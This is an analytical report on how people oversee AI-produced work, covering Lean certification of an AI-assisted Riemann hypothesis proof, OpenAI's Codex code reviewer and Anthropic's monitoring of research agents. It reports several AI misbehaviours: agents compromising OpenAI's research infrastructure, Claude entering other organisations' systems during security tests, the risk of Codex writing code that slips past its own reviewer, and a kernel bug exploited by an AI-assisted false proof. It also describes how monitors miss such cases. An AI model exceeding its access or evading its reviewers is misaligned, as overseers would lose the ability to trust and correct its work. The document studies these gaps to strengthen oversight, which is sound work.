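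The statement is one line long, but its meaning depends on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function, the complex numbers and everything those definitions build on. An error in any of these could change the statement's meaning without changing its text. Nobody had to review the concepts and intermediate theorems that Claude introduced, because a badly chosen one would either make the proof fail or do no harm. Anthropic relied on the same fact in a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Claude agents worked for eleven days and wrote all the intermediate statements, and the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line goal.

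An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a dishonest author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Authors can also leave gaps with a placeholder called "sorry". A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any that such gaps create. The manual treats three axioms as standard, including one that lets a mathematician pick an element from any non-empty collection. Alpöge's proof uses only those three.

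The kernel can also have bugs, and an AI-assisted proof had exploited one a few months earlier. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, on 25 July 2026. The kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after they received a report that isolated the fault.

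A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug too, because its developers had adapted that part of the kernel's code. Acceptance by all three checkers would therefore have been weaker evidence than it seemed. One of Lean's developers suggested that the bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them. If so, checkers will need to withstand much more determined searches for bugs than human mathematicians ever made.

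### What the certifiers did

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. The two communities organised their certification around them. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which sets out the checks in this order:

1. **Is the statement right?** The proof uses Mathlib's version, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
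2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** The communities wrote a new file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** The exported proof passed Lean's own kernel, con-leche, another checker called con-ron, and several more that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

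The third check matters because Lean lets authors change its notation, so a file could appear to state the Riemann hypothesis while meaning something else. Comparator compares the definitions underneath the notation. It also builds the author's files in a sealed-off environment and checks the exported proof outside it, where hostile code in those files cannot interfere. Con-leche and con-ron add further protection because each has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

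Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. Citing the log, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean passed all 175,187 files, though Sutherland had to raise a limit on computing steps for five of them. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the exported file of 61.5 billion bytes.

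Two more runs with the official kernel were still going on 22 November, the day after the certification. The communities had not waited for every check to finish, but the kernel had already accepted each file separately, and other checkers had accepted the whole proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors.

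### The 76,000-line version

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it and that most of the rest built mathematical tools the argument needed. Deleting unused code could remove only about 8% of the proof, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Within days, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* puts it at about 76,000 lines, alongside a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for people. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it, and then packaged it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

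Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the rewrite, while people gave direction and advice. The team ran the same kinds of checks on the new proof and it passed, so nobody had to trust Claude any further. By the article's rough conversion, the short version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. A determined specialist could read that, although no mathematician had done so when Sernau released it.

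Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the original proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. Whether people had oversight of this work depends on what they wanted from it. They had good control over finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because they had fixed the statement in advance, understood what the checks established, and would have rejected the proof if it had failed them. They still had most of the work to do if they wanted to learn why the hypothesis is true.

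The case also complicates Hardwig's requirement that a chain of trust should end with someone who has the evidence. Nobody had followed the argument for the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end. But the evidence was public, and anyone with enough computing power could test it without trusting Claude, Alpöge or the certifiers.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Programmers can use the same method for software. An AI can deliver a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and the reviewer reads the specification instead of the code. This saves a lot of work when the specification is much shorter than the program, but the reviewer has to notice what the specification leaves out.

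Take a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that the output must be in order, with no number larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this perfectly, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. Adding requirements rules out some wrong programs but not others, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

| What the specification requires | A wrong output that still passes |
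|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also has the same distinct values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order and has each value as often as the input does | None |

The last specification is the right one. For an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and an input $x$, it requires that

$$y_i \le y_j \text{ whenever } i<j, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{count}(v, y) = \operatorname{count}(v, x) \text{ for every value } v.$$

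Only the list 1, 3, 3 now passes. But the specification still sets no limit on running time. A program that tried every possible ordering until it found the right one would meet the specification, but 20 different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. At a billion orderings a second, the program could run for 77 years.

The engineer who approved the code for removing duplicate documents faces the same problem. An empty dataset would meet the specification "No document appears twice", so the engineer also has to require that every document in the input still appears in the output. A proof of both would rule out the fault that the tests could have missed. But companies often also want to remove near-duplicates, such as two slightly different copies of a news article, and somebody then has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates. A proof can show that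 the code applies the chosen threshold, but not that the threshold is good for training.

### Programs that come with proofs

People don't always have to write a specification for each program. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI models translated 1,276 statements from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on software verification, and proved that the translations were faithful. The company's tool generated the specifications. The models completed 97% of the translations on their own. People then solved six of the hardest in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the verification alone would have taken people two and a half years.

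This was possible because the textbook already determined what each translation had to mean, much as the old circuit does in an equivalence check. A program that does something new has no original to compare it with. The percentages also count completed proofs, so they do not measure how often a specification was wrong or too weak. Since one tool generated all the specifications, a mistake in that tool could have affected many translations.

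Even a good specification may not describe the program that people run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can prove that a given language model generated a given reply. A customer could use it to check that a company had not substituted a cheaper model. The developers proved in Lean that the method is sound, but they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements to find out, and the program that generates the proofs needs an ordinary audit.

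FlashProve can prove which model produced a reply, but not whether the reply was good. Most changes to a model's training are meant to improve qualities of this second kind, such as helpfulness. "Make the model more helpful" cannot yet be stated as a theorem, because whether an answer helps depends on what the user wanted and what happens when they act on it, and nobody has defined either exactly for every request. Even for a property that people can define exactly, a proof about a large model would have to deal with billions of learned numbers that no programmer chose.

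Developers can instead require that the new model beat the old one on a set of test questions, or that human raters prefer its answers. These requirements are precise, but they leave the same kind of gap as the first sorting specification. A model might win over the raters with flattery, or do well on the test questions and worse on everything else. Reviewers still have to use their own judgment to decide whether such a change is an improvement, and they increasingly consult another AI model.

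## OpenAI's code reviewer, built on the model that writes the code

An AI model reviews every change to OpenAI's internal code. The reviewer is part of Codex, the same model that OpenAI's engineers use to write code. Most software changes have no complete specification, so the reviewer cannot prove a change correct the way an equivalence checker or Lean can. An engineer has to decide how much to rely on its assessment.

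### How the reviewer works

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes the system. Most earlier tools gave a model only the edited lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. That was fast, but a change that looks fine in isolation can still break something elsewhere. If an engineer changes a function to return file sizes in megabytes instead of bytes, the edited lines may contain no mistake, but a program in another folder that still expects bytes will start to go wrong. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, so it can find that program and test it.

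OpenAI first gave these abilities to GPT-5, a general model, which then caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from 2024, influenced the design but handled only simpler tasks.

Trębacz said in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a November 2025 talk with the same title as the post, that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge the reviewer's comments on code they did not maintain. Several times, Trębacz had dismissed a comment as wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that "Codex was right and I was the fool". Engineers can check the AI's verdict, but it may take an hour, and few people will spend that long on each comment.

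### What the comment figures measure

The reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

These figures show that engineers take the comments seriously, but not how many of the comments are right. An author may put off fixing a real fault, or make a harmless edit to satisfy a mistaken comment, especially since Codex often helps with the edit. The figures also don't measure missed faults. The reviewer made no comment on the other 64% of Codex's pull requests, some of which may have had faults.

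Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code and that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened". They acknowledge that the two groups of changes may differ. A bigger problem with the comparison is that if Codex overlooks some type of fault both when it writes code and when it reviews it, no comment appears and the fault affects neither percentage. Trębacz and colleagues also mention that fewer merged changes have needed a later bug fix. That is better evidence, because it can include faults the reviewer missed, but they give no numbers.

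### A test with less computing time

OpenAI also measured recall, the share of known faults that the reviewer finds. The researchers collected faults that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. They varied how much computing the newer reviewer could use and counted how many of these faults it found. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious ones with only a small fraction of the computing that Codex had used to write the code. This fits the idea that checking code can take less computing than writing it, because a model may have to try many approaches to write a correct change but needs only one failing case to reject a bad one.

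Recall was lower on Codex's code than on human code, though, and it fell faster as the reviewer was given less compute. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may not be equally hard to verify. Perhaps Codex avoids the easy faults while writing, so the ones that remain take more work to find. Or perhaps a reviewer with the same habits as the writer at first accepts the same reasoning and needs longer to question it. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, AI-written code needs more compute to review.

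The researchers needed an answer key, so the test covers only faults that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer reports something that isn't in the key, somebody would have to investigate whether it is a real fault or a false alarm. An AI reviewer also had to raise each fault before a person could confirm it, so if every version of the reviewer overlooks a certain type of fault, that type never enters the key. The reviewer could then score 100% while missing every fault of that type. Planted faults would help, because people can choose them without relying on what an earlier reviewer noticed.

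### The rule for showing a finding

Engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to make the comments more reliable. It wants the reviewer to show findings that score highly on this formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

$C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of having a person check a finding, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further damage if the finding is wrong. The formula describes what OpenAI wants from the reviewer, but OpenAI does not claim that the reviewer calculates a score each time. It gives no values for the costs, so the ones below are invented. They are in minutes, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is 20 in every row.

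| Chance that the finding is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 10 | +36 | Shown |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | −19 | Withheld |
| 5% | 2,000 | 10 | +71 | Shown |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | −14 | Withheld |

For the finding at the top, the sum is $0.3 \times 200 - 10 - 0.7 \times 20 = 36$. With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer should show any finding with more than about a 14% chance of being correct.

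It makes sense to withhold the 5% finding. If engineers saw a hundred like it, they would lose 2,900 minutes to checks and false alarms and save 1,000 by fixing the five real faults. But withholding the findings leaves those five faults in the code. The tool controls which possible faults engineers see, and they get the same empty list of comments whether it found nothing or withheld a finding.

The decision also depends heavily on estimates of how serious a fault is and how long it takes to check. A 5% chance of a fault that would waste 2,000 minutes is worth showing, so a reviewer that underestimates the damage will withhold something important. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that AI reviewers are not very good at judging severity. Models from OpenAI and Google labelled 70% of the planted faults they found as major or critical, but gave the same labels to 55% of their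 apparent false alarms. Some of those may have been real faults that nobody had planted, so the true difference could be larger.

If a check takes an hour, as it sometimes did for Trębacz, even the 30% finding has a negative value under the formula. A reviewer that followed it would therefore tend to withhold the faults that are hardest to confirm, which engineers are probably unlikely to find without help.

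People can still control what the reviewer withholds. OpenAI lets developers give it written instructions for a particular project or folder, so a team could ask for every suspicion about code that trains a model and only the serious faults in a researcher's notebook. OpenAI itself uses a different balance when training Codex to write code, where automatic checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible because their false alarms don't waste an engineer's time. A team has real control over the review if it chooses its threshold knowing roughly which findings will be withheld. It could find out by saving the withheld findings and having an engineer investigate a random sample.

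### When the person and the AI miss the same faults

An engineer who also reads the code may notice problems the AI missed. This helps less if the engineer and the AI tend to miss the same problems.

Say that the AI misses 20% of faults and the engineer misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6%. More generally, if the AI misses a share $a$ of the faults, the person misses a share $b$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

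$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a fault is $0.06 + 0.5 \times 0.183$, or about 15%. Out of 1,000 faults, about 150 get past both reviewers, compared with 60 if there were no correlation.

The change is more striking among the 200 of the 1,000 faults that the AI misses, which are the ones where the company most needs a person. An independent engineer would catch 140 of these, but an engineer whose errors are correlated with the AI's catches only about 48. The engineer still misses 30% of faults overall, so a company that measured only the engineer's error rate would not notice the problem.

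Some correlation is unavoidable because some faults are hard for anyone to see, but the AI's verdict can also create it. In the example, the engineer misses about 76% of the faults that the AI missed and only 19% of the ones it caught. An engineer who investigates every comment but skims code without comments could produce this pattern, even if they would have made quite different mistakes from the AI when working alone. Companies could reduce this effect by having engineers record their own view of an important change before they see the AI's, though this would take them more time.

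### Shared blind spots between models

When one model both writes and reviews code, there is a further reason to expect shared errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that a reviewer from the writer's own model family will have the same blind spots. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that Codex is learning to write code that gets past its own reviewer, but they say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

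The obvious remedy is to use a different model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how different the available models really are. They started from a measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often this would happen by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

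If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If they actually match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues then refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how confident each model was.

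Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

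This is a serious problem for AI review because companies will want the most capable reviewers, and those may have the most similar blind spots. But Goel and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and they did not establish what caused the correlation they found. A reviewer that can run code may also catch a mistake it would otherwise share with the writer, because the program's output can reveal the mistake.

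*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. After adjustment for features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on those questions and 7 points more often on another set. Choosing a reviewer from another company would therefore have removed only a small part of the overlap.

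More recent measurements differ on how much using a different model helps. In a forecasting experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.43 between leading models from different companies, but it used only 41 questions, and a provisional regrading of the answers lowered the average to 0.21.

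None of this comes from code review, but the forecasting figures give a rough idea of what is at stake. For two AI reviewers that each miss 20% of faults, the formula gives:

| Correlation between their misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.40 (different families, in forecasting) | 10% |
| 0.68 (same model, in forecasting) | 15% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% |

### Whether another company's model helps

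Two experiments in 2026 tested this on code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer could not run the code. It either kept the solution or replaced it with a corrected one. The table gives the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

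| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own work a good deal, so review can help even when the same model writes and reviews the code. Claude improved Codex's work more, but when Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence. Claude alone did slightly better than Codex with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost. OpenAI's reviewer only comments on the code, so its mistakes do less direct damage as long as the author can recognise them.

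Song planted 150 faults in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the faults, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed 65. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the programs, however, Claude did somewhat better than the outside models. The results also depend on software that matched review comments to faults, and Song did not check its matches by hand.

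*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a less favourable result from testing five AI reviewers on 150 code samples. Adding a second model to Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly turned up the same faults and added false alarms. On 19 samples, none of the five reviewers found anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes earlier research in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

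A company therefore has good reason to add a capable reviewer from elsewhere, but it can't assume that multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates gives the share of faults that both will miss. It would do better to measure that share by planting faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also points out that AI reviewers, however many there are, will judge a change against a specification that they did not write and cannot question.

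### Overreliance and review at other companies

Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee when it is only one layer of defence. By the time of the talk, Trębacz was already seeing people rely on the reviewer this way. OpenAI monitors how many faults slip through, and Trębacz said the problem was not yet prominent.

A study of another company shows how human review can shrink once AI review is available. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, developers were submitting about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had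 grown by only 50%.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Some of the silent reviewers may still have read carefully and found nothing to say. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

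The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring if oversight is defined in terms of harm, as Gaube et al. define it. It is less reassuring if oversight requires understanding, because people were examining less of the code. He et al. warn that counting reversals misses many defects and the slow build-up of code that is hard to maintain. Their results also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

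Engineers' own accounts are only partly more favourable. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. According to Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. But only 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as human-written code, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

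CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. The company benefits if managers believe that review is a bottleneck and that coding agents should not check their own work, so those results warrant some caution. The survey also relied on people's own reports of what they do.

Kerner reports that 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This is less encouraging than it looks, because verifying flags only protects against false alarms. The danger for a team that relies too much on the AI is the defects it fails to flag. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most would have trouble finding out how many the AI had missed.

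### The decisions that OpenAI says people still make

In *Research acceleration* (2026), a broader account of its research published in September, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By then, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend the account was published.

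Some of OpenAI's evidence supports its claim that people decide. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. However, OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess the tasks, so this evidence depends partly on an AI's judgment.

A better example came in July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. People had the power to stop the work and used it, but only after the agents had done something nobody intended.

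Deciding when to pause or release a model is also different from knowing what went into it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes a small team that built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. People may review the team's pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Engineers choose the work, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results, while Codex often merges its own changes.

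That team was building a product, and its rules may not apply to the code that trains OpenAI's models. But its example shows that a company can truthfully say that people decide what to build and whether to release it, even when no person has read most of the code changes. Those people then depend on what the agents and reviewers report. If a fault in the training data code scores −19 and never appears as a comment, the person who approves the finished model has no reason to ask about it.

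## How Anthropic decides which AI research work a person sees

Anthropic's engineers, like OpenAI's, now rely on AI to write most of their code and help review it. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to go through the records of its research agents and pick out a few for people to read. According to figures Anthropic has published, people read roughly one record in a million.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted only lines that it could trace to Claude and that had gone into production. Software generated some of the other lines automatically, so people wrote less than a fifth. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure also includes scripts and experimental code. In the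 second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

That multiple exaggerates how much faster the research is going. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Using standard economic models, and assuming that the new code is as good as the old, Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa adds that the mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person. The raw volume of code still matters for reviewers, because a person or an AI has to read all of it.

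Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If writing code takes a share $w$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-w) + w/s}.$$

If writing used to take 80% of the time and review 20%, making writing eight times faster makes the whole process only 3.3 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only five times faster. Beyond that, a company can go faster only if people review more quickly or review less.

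### The automated reviewer and the bugs it would have caught

A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge the changes. Anthropic does not say in the essay whether a person must also approve each change.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code changes and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude, before those bugs reached production. That is a good result, because all of these bugs had got past the checks Anthropic had at the time. It also suggests that the reviewer and the company's engineers don't miss all the same bugs.

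But the test only supports using the AI reviewer alongside human review. It doesn't show that the AI could replace human review, because it leaves out all the bugs that people had caught. Suppose engineers used to catch 900 of every 1,000 bugs. If the AI catches a third of the remaining 100, 67 get through. If the company then drops human review, and the AI catches 80% of the 900 that people used to find, another 180 get through, for a total of 247.

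The old bugs also differ from the ones that matter most for the design of AI. Anthropic's engineers wrote the code that contained them, but Claude writes most of today's code, and a model may overlook the kind of mistake it makes itself, for the reasons discussed with OpenAI's reviewer. The collection also includes only bugs that caused an incident. People quickly notice when a website stops working, but training code that deletes the wrong documents may never cause a visible incident. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate either, which makes the result hard to interpret, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs.

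### What it means for Claude to lead a task

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, moves from code to research as a whole. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint describes these four levels:

| Level | How people and AI divide the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part |
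| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution on its own |

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

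The definition of "leads" includes a human supervisor, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how good the supervision was. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody could have studied each fix in the time available as closely as a human author would have. But the engineer could see that these errors had become a thousand times rarer, which is strong evidence, independent of Claude's account, that the fixes worked. It doesn't show whether any of them broke something else.

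Claude produced the ratings behind the 26% figure, using internal records such as Slack messages. Those records may show that an engineer wrote the prompt and accepted the result, but often won't show whether the engineer read the code in between. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. People could check the ratings fairly easily by rating a random 400 of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. This would give them their own estimate of the share, accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

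Anthropic's June essay describes a useful check on Claude as a judge. The researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked several Claude models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't simply favour AI, though this doesn't establish how often its verdicts are right.

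The essay's figure for successful coding sessions has a different problem. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions passed in May. But an engineer who overlooks a fault won't correct it, so the success rate could rise because Claude improved or because engineers were paying less attention.

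### From a billion decisions to fifty transcripts

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Two automated systems watched them, according to Mint:

1. An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it checked over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions.
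2. An offline monitor reads transcripts, the records of what agents did, after the event. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review.
3. That further review passes about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week to people.

In the last step, escalation, about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts reaches a person. Business Today reports that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If it flags 100,000 a week, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million transcripts, and people see one in every one or two million.

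A low number of escalations could mean that the agents rarely do anything worrying, or that the monitors rarely detect it. The limit of about 50 is harmless if only that many cases were serious enough to need a person. But if staff only have time to read that many, the next case on the list may be nearly as bad as the last one they read.

Anthropic also designed the monitors to catch different problems from those a code reviewer looks for: immediate threats, and harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. If an agent accidentally deletes some good documents while removing duplicates, its transcript would therefore probably never reach a person through the monitors. Catching such mistakes depends on code review and on whoever checks the resulting data.

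An automated search at Anthropic has already missed something important. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, when an outside request led them to collect the records again for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

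The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It was far broader than the earlier search, but four known incidents are a small sample for judging how many it would miss. Even a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, if it caught or missed each one independently. Its designers also knew about the four incidents in advance.

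### Reading a random sample of the rest

People can test this kind of selection without trusting the monitors. They read a random sample of the transcripts that nobody escalated and count the serious problems. Because the sample is random, the monitors' blind spots can't keep problems out of it.

Suppose that a share $p$ of these transcripts contains a serious problem, and that a reader always recognises one. The chance of reading $n$ random transcripts and finding no problem is

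$$(1-p)^n.$$

If one transcript in 1,000 had a serious problem, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. So if people read 3,000 transcripts and find no serious problems, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. More generally, if they find none in $n$ transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$.

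The result is less comforting when the total is 50 million transcripts a week, the lower of the two estimates above:

| Random transcripts read, with no serious problem found | Rate that the sample rules out (95% confidence) | Problems per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 | 2.9 million |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 50 |

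A sample of 3,000 transcripts would show that the monitors aren't missing some common kind of failure, but not that they catch most of the rare ones, because there might still be thousands of those every week. Planting known examples and counting how many reach a person is a better test for rare problems. Even one serious problem in the sample would be important, though, because it would suggest a rate of around 17,000 a week, although with so little data the true number could be much lower or higher.

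Reading the sample would take a modest amount of work. At ten minutes per transcript, one full-time reader could finish 3,000 in about three months. Long agent sessions could take far longer, and readers would be tempted to ask an AI for summaries, which would bring back the dependence on AI that the sample is meant to avoid. Readers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the serious problems, 3,000 transcripts with no problems found support a rate of serious problems below one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. A sample of separate transcripts can also miss a problem that shows up only when someone reads several agents' work together.

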